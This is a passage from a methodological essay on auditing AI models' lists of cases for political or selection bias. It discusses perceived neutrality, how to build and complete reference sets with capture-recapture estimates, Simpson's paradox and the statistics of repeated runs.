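Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. People also trusted the neutral answers more and said they were more likely to use the models that wrote them, although the increase in Republicans' interest was modest. In a later round of the study, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers as better in quality when they considered them unslanted.

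This improvement may not carry over to lists. According to Harrison, the neutral answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", which a list of ten surnames can't include. But one of Google's neutral answers on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides, so the instruction can change the content as well as the tone. An evaluator would have to check whether the instruction also changes which ministers the model names.

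Readers are also better at noticing a missing argument than a missing case. Most adults have heard that the death penalty might deter murder, so they can notice when an answer omits that argument. Far fewer could name the corrupt ministers missing from a list.

Asking readers directly whether an answer includes their own view may mostly measure whether they liked the answer. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate models' answers on approval, bias, fairness, inclusion of their view and other qualities. The ratings correlated strongly with one another.

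#### How much room the answer had

Readers' expectations also depend on an answer's length. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reused the Stanford study's questions for the Washington Post but limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning, right-leaning or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers.

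The blog post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes a replication that removed the restrictions one at a time. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments. The first row contains the Post's own figures, which the replication nearly reproduced.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions, with a 30-word limit | 80% | 43% |
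| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No added instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No added instructions, fringe questions excluded | 16% | 0% |

Much of the apparent slant disappeared when the models could write longer answers and had fewer instructions. The remaining instructions included "Do not give the essay a title", and the blog post suggests that the word "essay" may have prompted the models to argue for one side. The answers under the word limit were still one-sided, and a limit alone doesn't explain why they favoured the left. But people who know an answer is limited to 30 words may not expect it to cover both sides. An evaluator should therefore tell survey respondents how long the list can be.

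The last row depends on a rule about which expectations count. The replication kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule excluded a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. In Schaul's test, Gemini gave both sides of that question, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. Few readers would consider leaving out that argument a serious omission, but the 30 percent threshold would also exclude any other position that only a small minority holds.

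### Cases that few readers know

The main objection to this view is that a majority's expectations can exclude little-known cases. If few people have heard of a massacre in a remote province, few will expect to see it in a list, and a model can omit it every time without failing the test. A survey of expectations, like a poll on the worst scandals, may also partly reproduce newspapers' choices about what to cover. As more people learn history from chatbots, it could reproduce the models' choices of examples too.

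AllFaith has a version of this problem because it gives credit for mentioning any religion. A model that mentioned only Christianity would score as well as one that also mentioned Judaism, Islam and Hinduism where they were relevant.

Defenders of the view can respond by measuring each group's expectations separately. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer using the approval it gets from each side of an issue, s₁ and s₂. They first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest

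|s₁ − s₂|

so that a large group can't outvote a small one. The best answer by this measure was most often one that gave each side a short paragraph. On average, these balanced answers scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal side, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers that argued for only one side scored about 0.75 with that side and less than 0.5 with the other.

Even an answer that both sides approve of equally loses some approval when people object to seeing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percentage points lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. One participant complained that a balanced answer about school vouchers presented two sides when there was only one. Readers might similarly object to a fair list of massacres because it includes one by their own country.

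Some questions also divide people into more than two groups. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) grouped survey participants by their opinions and had them rate how well models' answers represented their views. A viewpoint counted as covered if the people who held it gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The study found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only two of these, held by 61 percent and 5 percent of participants, would score 0.33 if every viewpoint counted equally and about 0.66 if each were weighted by its share of participants.

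Giving each group's expectations equal weight would protect the massacre in the remote province from being omitted, if the province's residents count as a group. A survey weighted by population would give their expectations almost no weight. However, the evaluator has to decide what makes a group, and splitting one group into two doubles its influence.

Perceived neutrality may be a poor guide to whether an answer covers every group. Among seven models that appeared in both studies, those that people in the Stanford study saw as less slanted tended to cover fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time. It is still plausible, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, that a bland answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

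Small groups may not appear in the survey at all. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had 1,208 participants answer three of 60 questions each, so about 60 people answered each question. More than half of random samples that size would include nobody from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population.

The evaluator can instead give readers a short description of every case before asking them to choose, as in the survey about ministers. Readers could then pick a massacre they had never heard of, so their choices would be closer to informed judgements of importance and would no longer show the expectations they brought to the question. The choices would also depend on the evaluator's reference set, because readers can't choose a massacre the evaluator failed to find.

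## Whether a reference set can be made complete enough

Readers can only choose from the cases an evaluator has found. The mirror and importance views depend on the same search, and so do matched pairs, though matched pairs need fewer cases. Few subjects have a complete register like the one for the 60 ministers, so an evaluator has to know which conclusions an incomplete list can support.

### Building the list

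In an invented example, a northern and a southern army both massacred civilians during a civil war. The evaluator starts with a membership rule, for example that soldiers of one army killed at least 20 unarmed people in one place within 24 hours. The rule also has to fix dates and borders, or people will argue later about whether a killing two days after the ceasefire counts. The evaluator should write all of this down before anyone sees a model's answer. An evaluator who already knows that a model named mostly northern massacres might unintentionally pick a threshold that makes the answer look right or wrong.

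The threshold can change the balance of the list as well as its length. If the northern army killed mostly in small raids, raising the minimum from 20 deaths to 100 would remove mostly northern cases. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used two membership rules in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* when they counted the mathematical theorems that models could list. One rule accepted only names containing the word "theorem", and the other also accepted names containing any of 11 related words, such as "lemma" and "law". The narrow rule covered only about a tenth of the 24,762 concepts they had identified. It makes sense to report results under more than one reasonable rule.

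The next step is to choose sources, preferably a mix that omits cases for different reasons, such as court files, exhumation reports, foreign newspapers and local histories. The evaluator should note which sources mention each case, because estimates of what is missing rely on those notes.

The same massacre may be listed under a village, a river or a date, so each case needs one identifier and a list of all its names. Li and colleagues treated two theorem names as the same if they led to the same web page, and merged disease names that shared a code in a medical database. Massacres seldom have codes, so the evaluator has to compare places, dates and death tolls. Miscounting how many cases a set of killings makes is just as risky as failing to merge names. Killings in five neighbouring villages over three days could be one massacre or five, and the same rule has to apply to both armies.

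Some cases will stay doubtful, perhaps because estimates of the dead run from 15 to 40. The evaluator should keep these in a separate file, with the reason for the doubt, and calculate every result with and without them. Even events that sound easy to count can be hard to code consistently. *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* (Ortiz, Myers and colleagues, 2005), a review of research that uses newspapers to count protests and other political events, cites a study in which reliability between coders was only 54 percent for the frequency of coups.

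### Where to look for missing cases

White could study what Mr. Gates rejected because the news agencies had sent him everything he chose from. In *New Media and the Polarization of American Political Discourse*, Baum and Groeling (2008) took a similar approach to online news around the 2006 midterm election, collecting every story in the "top political news" sections of AP and Reuters. They checked which of these stories each agency put on its top news page, and which appeared on Fox News's website, the left-wing blog Daily Kos and the right-wing site Free Republic. Those three sites showed more partisan filtering, while the agencies relied more on traditional ideas of newsworthiness.

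A feed is a closed set, so the evaluator can see every story in it that was rejected. But the comparison leaves out any story that neither agency considered top political news. An evaluator who used an encyclopedia's list of massacres as the feed would likewise miss any massacre its editors had left out.

Official records are closer to the events than newspaper reports are. Since the 1990s, sociologists have compared newspaper reports of protests with police and other government records, including permits for demonstrations. According to Ortiz and colleagues, the most consistent finding is that newspapers are more likely to report more intense events, especially larger ones. Conflict and the backing of an organisation also make coverage more likely. Permit records miss spontaneous protests and those whose organisers refuse to apply, and the best official records of a massacre may be held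 by the army that committed it.

A third approach is to pool the output of many systems. In *Measuring search engine bias*, Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi (2005) approximated a fair set of results for a query by combining the results of several search engines, then measured how far each engine differed from that set. Bias varied by subject, but the choice of search terms explained little of the variation.

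Pooling works better when the contributors have opposing reasons to omit things. Galeazzi, Peruzzi and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda*, collected six years of social media posts about vaccines from nearly all Italian news outlets, including ones that fact-checkers considered questionable. The pool included every event that at least one outlet covered, and software classified each event as adverse, neutral or positive for vaccination. Questionable outlets strongly favoured adverse events, while most reliable outlets were fairly balanced with a slight preference for positive ones. The researchers compared the outlets with one another and did not try to count every vaccine-related event.

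A pooled reference set leaves out whatever all its contributors missed. This is a serious weakness when the contributors are language models, which learn from much of the same text. If ten models all omit a massacre, their agreement is not ten independent pieces of evidence that it was unimportant. Pooling also treats the most common selection as the standard, so if nine out of ten engines share a slant, the one without it will look biased.

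### Why gaps in the press are hard to correct

Many reference sets will rely on newspapers, because they are the only continuous record of some events. Ortiz and colleagues describe how newspapers report only some events, and researchers then collect only some of those reports, often from one or two papers. Searching every newspaper would find the remaining reports, but not the events that no newspaper covered.

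The gap measured in one period can be used to correct another only if newspapers keep missing the same kinds of events at the same rates, and Ortiz and colleagues argue that they don't. They reanalysed data on American riots in 1968 and 1969 to see what predicted coverage in the New York Times. Four factors were statistically significant in 1968, and only two of those were still significant in 1969. A correction based on 1968 would have adjusted for the size of a city's Black population, which was no longer a significant factor in 1969.

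This comparison is weaker evidence of instability than it looks. The coefficient for a city's Black population was 1.84 in 1968 and 1.22 in 1969, each with a standard error of about 0.6, so the underlying effect may not have changed. Myers and Caniglia found better evidence in an earlier study of the same riots, where the share of events that a single newspaper covered ranged from over 60 percent in some months to under 20 percent in others, though a changing mix of events could explain part of that variation. In a 2004 review, Earl, Martin and colleagues were more favourable, concluding that newspaper data were largely sound if researchers used them with care.

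Adding sources doesn't always make a reference set more accurate. Myers and Caniglia compared the New York Times and the Washington Post with all American daily newspapers, and found that adding the Post to the Times sometimes made the data less accurate. Both papers are large and national, so the Post may add more of the kinds of cases that the Times already over-represents. The Times was 30 times as likely to report a riot in New York City as one elsewhere.

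Ortiz and colleagues also simulated how gaps can create a false pattern. They gave 100 imaginary cities random Black population shares and random numbers of riots, so the two were unrelated. Then they deleted up to four riots per city, deleting more where the population was whiter. Over 100 repetitions, the average correlation between a city's Black population share and its recorded riots rose from almost zero to 0.32. A reference set of massacres could mislead in the same way. If newspapers overlooked killings in the south, the northern army would appear to have committed a larger share of the massacres than it did.

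### Estimating how many cases are missing

Researchers can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases both have missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them and count how many marked animals appear in a second catch. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects a team of inspectors missed.

Suppose one researcher finds 40 massacres in court files, another finds 50 in exhumation reports, and 20 are on both lists. The second list contains half of the cases on the first. If it also contains half of all massacres, there must be 100 in total. With n₁ and n₂ as the lengths of the lists and m as the number of shared cases, the estimate is

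N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

The merged list holds 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 massacres, which leaves an estimated 30 that appear on neither list.

The estimate is rough. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a variant known as the Chapman estimate:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

This gives an estimate of 98.6 massacres, with a conventional 95 percent range of about 76 to 121. The merged list could therefore be missing between 6 and 51 cases.

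Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) set out the simple formula's four assumptions in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates*. The population must stay the same between the two lists. Every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other. The researchers must also match cases between the lists without error. A war that ended decades ago meets the first assumption, but the others often fail.

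#### When the lists are not independent

If both researchers had relied on the same newspapers, they would have found many of the same massacres. The table shows what happens to the estimate when the lists still have 40 and 50 cases and the true total is still 100.

| Cases on both lists | Cases on the merged list | Estimated total | Cases missing, by the estimate | Cases really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
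| 10 | 80 | 200 | 120 | 20 |
| 20 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 32 | 58 | 62.5 | 4.5 | 42 |

Shared sources make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With 32 shared cases, the evaluator would conclude that the search was nearly finished when 42 massacres were still missing. If the lists tend to cover different cases, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. For example, if one researcher worked mainly in northern archives and the other mainly in southern ones, the lists might share only ten cases, and the estimate would double.

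Differences in fame also lower the estimate, even if the two researchers work independently. Suppose 40 of the 100 massacres are famous and 60 are obscure. The first list includes 70 percent of the famous ones and 20 percent of the obscure ones, or 40 in total. The second includes 80 percent of the famous ones and 30 percent of the obscure ones, or 50 in total. On average the lists share about 26 cases, mostly famous ones, so the estimate is about 77 instead of 100.

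The evaluator can fix this by making separate estimates for famous and obscure cases. On the same assumptions, the estimate is 28 × 32 / 22.4 = 40 for the famous group and 12 × 18 / 3.6 = 60 for the obscure group. Real cases don't divide so neatly into famous and obscure, and the estimate for the obscure group depends on an overlap of three or four massacres.

Matching errors usually push the estimate up. If the researchers fail to match five of the 20 shared massacres because the lists use different names for them, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 133. The merged list then contains 75 entries for 70 massacres. False entries have a similar effect. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* shows that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true count divided by the other list's precision. For example, combining a full register of 60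 ministers with a list of 50 names, ten of them wrong, gives an estimate of 60 × 50 / 40 = 75 ministers.

#### Adding a third list

Three lists allow a weaker assumption than independence. A case can appear on the lists in seven combinations, such as only the first or the first and third, and the researcher can count all seven. The number on none of the lists is then

missing = (a × b × c × abc) / (ab × ac × bc)

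where a is the number of cases only on the first list, ab the number on the first two but not the third, and abc the number on all three. If 10, 12 and 8 massacres appear on only one list, 8, 6 and 8 appear on exactly two, and 12 appear on all three, the estimate is 30 missing cases on top of the 64 found.

This formula allows any two lists to draw on the same material, provided the strength of the link between them doesn't depend on whether a case is on the third. That condition can't be tested from the three lists, because it involves the cases on none of them. The estimate can also change a lot when a count changes slightly. With eight massacres on all three lists instead of 12, the estimated number of missing cases would drop from 30 to 20.

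Dulce Rubio and colleagues used three lists to estimate deaths in Gaza between October 7, 2023 and June 30, 2024. Their method let a person's chance of being on a list vary with characteristics such as age, and allowed for records missing those details. They estimated 59,441 deaths (95 percent interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 26 percent more than the official count and about 10 percent less than previous estimates.

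An evaluator can use such a total to tell that a reference set is probably missing a third of the massacres, and can use separate totals for each army to correct a baseline. But the total doesn't identify the missing massacres, so the evaluator still can't check whether a model lists them.

### Estimating what a model has not yet listed

A single set of repeated answers also contains clues about what is missing. When ecologists find many species only once in a survey, they expect that others have escaped notice altogether. The Good-Turing estimate of a sample's coverage is

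C = 1 − f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies this formula to language models by treating each distinct meaning among a model's answers as a species. For lists, suppose 100 answers mention massacres 1,000 times and 25 massacres come up only once. Coverage is then 0.975, so about 2.5 percent of further mentions should be of massacres that the model hasn't named yet.

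Li and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to lists. They repeatedly asked nine models for theorems and diseases, up to 30,000 times with 20 theorems per request. They removed names they couldn't verify, merged duplicates and counted how often each item appeared. From the number of rare items, they estimated how many new ones would appear if they made 100 times as many additional requests.

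The estimates changed some comparisons between models. GPT-3.5 listed 868 theorems and GPT-4o only 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. Li and colleagues say that models typically express 20 to 50 percent of their estimated knowledge. That range doesn't fit their counts of theorems and diseases very well, since the models listed more than half of the estimated total in 22 of the 36 results.

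Extrapolating this far also produced some impossible results, with estimates for a subset exceeding those for the whole set. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 was 241 items with "theorem" in the name, but only 203 when other kinds of mathematical result were counted too. The estimates for Gemini 1.5 Flash had the same problem. For Mistral 7B, the estimate for diseases of particular parts of the body was higher than the estimate for all human diseases. Individual totals therefore deserve little trust, at least when extrapolated to 100 times the original sample.

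Even a perfect estimate of this kind would cover only the answers the model could give, so it would leave out any massacre the model would never list. An evaluator can use the method to judge when further sampling of a model is no longer worthwhile, but not to complete the reference set.

### A roster that missed almost everyone

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, July 2026), a study of recommendations for estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers, showed how badly a plausible reference set can fail. Żatuchin put 120 questions, such as who the best estate agent in Warsaw is, to four models with web search. Each model answered each question five times, giving 2,400 answers. Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of AI visibility and paid for the study.

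The roster contained 939 people in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Lithuania and Estonia. To qualify, a person needed a working public LinkedIn profile that showed them in the relevant job. This rule was clear and easy to check, but LinkedIn's search determined who came up, and nobody knew what fraction of each profession it had found. The roster also covered whole countries although every prompt named a city, and only 16 percent of the Polish entries could be tied to the city in the prompt.

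The answers contained 27,293 strings shaped like personal names, and the roster matched 128 of them, or 0.47 percent. Many of the others were company names or ordinary phrases. A detector that did not use the roster found 1,876 mentions of individuals. The 128 matches are equal to 6.8 percent of that number, which is a fairer measure of the roster's coverage. The true share may be lower, because the detector found only 62 percent of the 128 matches and so probably missed many other people.

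| Market | Answers naming someone on the roster | Answers naming any individual, by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Baltic states | 14.0% | 32.3% |
| Poland | 0% | 31.3% |
| Ireland | 0.5% | 22.9% |
| Netherlands | 0.5% | 13.8% |

Judged by the roster, models never named Polish professionals, although they did so in almost a third of the answers. Each market's roster had between 219 and 255 people, regardless of the market's size. Żatuchin argues that the measured rate falls as the market grows, because a list of fixed length covers a smaller share of it. This would explain the contrast between Poland and the Baltic states even if the models behaved the same way in both.

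Some names also failed to match because of their spelling. Żatuchin put every roster name into a simple sentence and ran the matching software on it, and the software missed 14 percent of the names. The failure rate was 4 percent for the Baltic states and 34 percent for the Netherlands. The software missed all 67 Dutch names with a lower-case particle, such as "van". Names that began with an accented capital could never match, so one Baltic car salesperson whom the models named in 19 answers scored zero in all of them.

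These errors were still a smaller problem than the choice of people. The software had matched 128 mentions, and a search for the roster's names in their original spelling found 43 more that it had missed. In Poland, where surnames change their endings according to grammar, a looser comparison of word stems found no further matches, so better spelling rules would not have improved the Polish result.

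Żatuchin's commercial interest is a reason for caution, especially about the claim that individuals need their own way of measuring visibility. But Żatuchin replaced the roster result with the detector as the main measure, even though the roster result had initially supported the company's sales argument more strongly. Others can also recalculate the figures from the published data and code.

For lists of massacres, the evaluator should keep every name that doesn't match the reference set. Someone who doesn't know which model produced the name should check it against the membership rule. If it qualifies, the evaluator should add it to the set for every model. These additions skew the set towards cases that models tend to name, so the evaluator should also report results for the original set.

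### What an incomplete set can support

An incomplete reference set can still support comparisons between groups if it misses the same proportion of each group. Suppose 60 of the 100 massacres were northern and 40 were southern. A reference set with 70 percent of each has 42 northern and 28 southern cases, so the northern share is still 60 percent. A set with 80 percent of the northern massacres and 55 percent of the southern ones also has 70 cases, but its northern share is 69 percent. Under the mirror view, a fair list of six northern and four southern massacres would then appear to favour southern cases. The size of a reference set is therefore weak evidence of whether its baseline is right.

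An incomplete reference set can distort absolute recall even when its gaps are equal. If a model's answers name 35 of the 70 massacres in the set and no others that qualify, its measured recall is 50 percent. If the true total is the estimated 100, its recall is 35 percent, and across the range of 76 to 121 the figure is between 29 and 46 percent. An evaluator can report the 50 percent as recall of the known cases, but not as the share of all massacres that the model named.

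Comparing the model's recall of the two armies' massacres also requires that the cases missing from the reference set be about equally obscure on both sides. If local historians have documented even small massacres in the north, while the southern part of the set contains only famous ones, a model that favours famous cases will have higher recall for the south. The gap would reflect how thoroughly historians documented each region's massacres. Comparing only massacres with similar death tolls and press coverage would reduce this problem.

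Incomplete sets can also rank models wrongly. Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, studied software that corrects grammar. Evaluators usually compared its output with two human corrections of each sentence, but even short sentences had an estimated 1,351 valid corrections on average. A perfect system would therefore have scored only 0.42 out of 1 on a standard measure. Two real systems scored higher, and existing systems generally made far fewer changes than a human would. Multiplying all the scores by a constant could not fix the problem, because the missing corrections hurt some systems more than others. Adding references helped slowly, and with 20 per sentence, a perfect system would still have matched one only about half the time.

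Lists of cases have the same weakness. If a model names ten famous massacres, all ten may be in the reference set, but if it names five famous and five obscure ones, the obscure ones may be missing from the set and look like mistakes. Checking unmatched names removes this penalty. Without that check, a score would reward models for naming mostly well-known cases, which is one way to produce the bias being measured.

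Some questions can be answered without a complete reference set. Edelman and Lockwood, in *Measuring Bias in "Organic" Web Search*, compared search engines and found that each linked to its own services more often than other engines linked to them. Google's results linked to Google's services more than three times as often as other engines' results did. This comparison didn't require a list of every relevant web page. It can't establish how many links to Google would have been right, but the quality of the services alone can't easily explain why each engine favoured its own. An evaluator can likewise measure the inclusion rate of any massacre already in the set, or compare matched pairs, without finding the other 30.

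For a comparison of groups, the evaluator can calculate how uneven the gaps would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose the set has 42 northern and 28 southern massacres, and a model's lists average five of each. The ratio to check is

(42 / 28) / (5 / 5) = 1.5

An even split would match the true proportions only if the set were 1.5 times as complete for northern massacres as for southern ones. The evaluator can test this by applying capture-recapture to each army separately. Suppose the court files contain 24 northern massacres, the exhumation reports contain 30, and 12 appear in both. The estimated northern total is then 60. For the south, lists of 16 and 20 that share eight give an estimate of 40. The set then seems to be 70 percent complete for each army, which supports the conclusion that the model's lists under-represent northern massacres.

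However, overlaps of only 12 and eight barely support a ratio of 1.5, so a third source would be worth the effort. It should have different gaps from the first two. If a southern government had kept both prosecutors and exhumation teams out of one district, both lists would miss the same massacres, and the southern total would look more complete than it was.

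## How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

With a full register of the 60 ministers, nobody has to estimate how many cases are missing, but evaluators can still disagree about whether a list with five names from each party is biased. The table scores that list against five baselines.

| Baseline | Places party A should have | Party A's actual five places |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all resignations (36 of 60) | 6 | 1 too few |
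| Readers' choices, in a survey with equal numbers of both parties' supporters | 5.5 | 0.5 too few |
| Equal numbers for both parties | 5 | Right |
| Share of press coverage, if party A's cases drew 40 percent of it | 4 | 1 too many |
| Share of severe cases (10 of 25) | 4 | 1 too many |

Party A's representation ratio ranges from 0.83 in the first row to 1.25 in the last two. The arithmetic is right in every row, and supporters of either party can find a row that supports their complaint. The agreement between the last two rows is weak confirmation because, if journalists give severe cases more space, the press baseline partly repeats the severity baseline.

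### A reversal after adjusting for severity

The last row assumes that only severe cases belong on the list. An evaluator who wants to keep all 60 cases can instead compare the parties within each level of severity.

| Cases | Party A's ministers listed | Party B's ministers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 4 of 10 (40%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Minor | 1 of 26 (4%) | 0 of 9 (0%) |
| All | 5 of 36 (14%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

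The list includes party A's ministers less often than party B's overall, but more often within each level of severity. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses in every part of it.

The reversal happens because each party's overall rate is an average of its two rates, weighted by its own mix of cases:

Party A: (10/36) × 40% + (26/36) × 3.8% = 13.9%

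Party B: (15/24) × 33.3% + (9/24) × 0% = 20.8%

Nine of the ten names on the list come from severe cases. Severe cases make up 63 percent of party B's resignations but 28 percent of party A's, so party B has a higher overall rate even though its rate is lower at each level of severity. If both parties had the same mix of 25 severe cases to 35 minor ones, party A's rate would be 18.9 percent and party B's 13.9 percent.

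*Simpson's Paradox* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives a real example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of known patients died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China. The entry also explains when such a reversal is possible. In the party comparison, severity would have to be related to both party and inclusion, so a reversal could not happen if the same share of each party's cases were severe.

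The reversal in this single list is fragile. If the model had named one fewer of party A's severe cases, party A's rate for severe cases would be 30 percent, below party B's. With nine severe cases and one minor case on the list, a selection that ignored party would include 4.3 of party A's ministers on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The actual count of five is only about half a standard deviation above that average. The reversal would deserve attention only if the same rates held across many lists.

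### Whether severity belongs in the comparison

Whether an evaluator should adjust for severity depends on what causes what, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The numbers alone are not enough to decide, because a case that calls for adjustment and one that does not can produce exactly the same table. If men recover from an illness more often than women and are less likely to take a drug, a study of the drug should compare men with men and women with women. But birth control pills affect the risk of blood clots partly by preventing pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A study of the pill's total effect should not hold pregnancy fixed, because that would remove part of the effect.

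If independent auditors measured the sums stolen in the same way for both parties, it is reasonable to adjust for severity, and party B's higher overall rate reflects its larger thefts. But if "severe" means that parliament held an inquiry, and party A used its majority to open inquiries mainly into party B, adjusting for severity would hide some of the slant that the evaluator is looking for.

In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) distinguish omitted-variable bias, which arises when a study leaves out a relevant factor, from included-variable bias, which arises when it controls for something it shouldn't. They illustrate included-variable bias with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little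 to do with job performance. A study that compared only employees with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap, because it would have accepted the disputed requirement as legitimate. Adjusting a list of ministers for the number of newspaper articles about each one can hide a slant in the same way.

Jung and colleagues also point out that choosing a pool of "qualified" people for comparison is much like choosing controls. An evaluator who compares the list with the 25 severe cases has controlled for severity, even without fitting an equation. Arguments about which baseline to use are therefore largely arguments about what to control for.

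Their own method uses all the available information to estimate one relevant quantity, then controls for that quantity alone. They applied it to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, estimating each person's chance of carrying a weapon and comparing how often the police searched people of different races with similar chances. The racial gaps were substantially larger than in an ordinary analysis that controlled for all the available information. An evaluator could similarly combine the facts about each minister into one importance score. A weapons search has a clear aim, but people disagree about the aim of a list of corrupt ministers, so someone would still have to decide what the score should measure.

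Adjusting for severity can change an odds ratio even when severity is unrelated to party. Suppose half of each party's cases are severe, and a long list includes 80 percent of party A's severe cases and 50 percent of party B's. For minor cases, the figures are 50 and 20 percent. The odds ratio is 4 at each severity level but 3.4 when the evaluator pools the levels. The difference in rates is 30 percentage points both within each level and overall. A change in an odds ratio after adjustment therefore doesn't prove that the original comparison was misleading, and it helps to report the difference in rates as well.

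### What one list of ten can show

Before debating which baseline is right, an evaluator should check whether chance could explain the gap. The hypergeometric distribution gives the chance of each split when someone draws names at random from a fixed group without replacement. For ten names from the 60 ministers, it is

P(k from party A) = C(36, k) × C(24, 10 − k) / C(60, 10)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The expected number from party A is six, but exactly six come up only 27 percent of the time. Five come up 21 percent of the time, and five or fewer 36 percent. Even three or fewer come up 4 percent of the time.

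Under the press baseline, each place on the list has a 40 percent chance of going to party A, and a list includes five or more of its ministers about 37 percent of the time. So a single list with five names from each party is unremarkable whether the right number for party A is six or four.

Averaging over repeated lists reduces this noise. Party A's count in random draws has a standard deviation of 1.43, so the average over R independent lists has a standard error of 1.43 / √R. With 16 lists, an evaluator would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of one name.

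But a model's answers aren't independent random draws from the register. If it names the same ten ministers in all 1,000 answers, the evaluator knows almost exactly what this prompt produces, but has learned little about whether party influenced the selection. If the model chose memorable surnames, for example, there would be a 36 percent chance that its list included five or fewer ministers from party A, the same as for one random draw.

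More runs can show that people who type this prompt see fewer of party A's ministers than the population baseline calls for. Showing that the model tends to omit party A's ministers in general takes more cases and more prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, where claims need wider intervals. NIST, the American standards agency that published the work, says in its summary, *New Report*, that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe.

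### How many times to repeat a prompt

An inclusion rate from repeated answers needs an interval around it. The Wilson interval works well even when the rate is close to 0 or 1. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of answers and z equal to 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Answers naming the minister | Inclusion rate | 95 percent interval |
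|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0 to 4% |
| 3 of 100 | 3% | 1 to 8% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22 to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 27 to 33% |
| 15 of 30 | 50% | 33 to 67% |

These intervals are for one prompt wording and one model version. They don't account for how much the rate would change with a different prompt.

No single number of runs suits every audit. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studies the question using brand recommendations. The measure is a reliability coefficient that runs from 0 to 1:

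G = V / (V + W/n)

V is the variance between prompts, W is the variance between repeated answers to one prompt, and n is the number of repeats. Five runs gave a G of 0.96 for 250 distinct questions, but only 0.27 for five versions of one question about gifts, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.52. The 250 questions differed widely in how many brands the models named, so a few runs were enough to tell them apart. The five versions differed little compared with the variation between repeated answers.

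Setting G to 0.8 gives n = 4 × W/V, so an evaluator can estimate the variances W and V in a small pilot and calculate the number of runs. If W is three times V, each prompt needs 12 runs. The first version of *The Dice Roll Method* recommended fixed numbers of runs instead. Żatuchin withdrew that recommendation because the reliability figures behind it matched the output of a synthetic data generator in the analysis code. In a new simulation, five runs had a 15 to 19 percent chance of detecting a large difference in a single cell of the study, and raising that chance to 80 percent took 15 to 25 runs. Failing to find a difference after five runs is therefore almost no evidence that there is no difference.

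Lowering the temperature makes answers more repeatable, but it is a poor way to reduce the number of runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature. At temperature zero, a minister with an inclusion rate of 0.55 might appear in every answer, while one with a rate of 0.45 disappears. The results would look more certain, but a difference of 0.10 would have become a difference of 1. For the same reason, evaluators should be careful about tuning the temperature for accuracy before an audit, as Espín-Noboa and Méndez did for each of their 22 models. The results then describe the models at settings that most users never choose.

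### Why 2,400 answers can be worth 407

Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than an answer to a new prompt. Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are identical. With m answers per prompt,

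design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of answers = actual number / design effect

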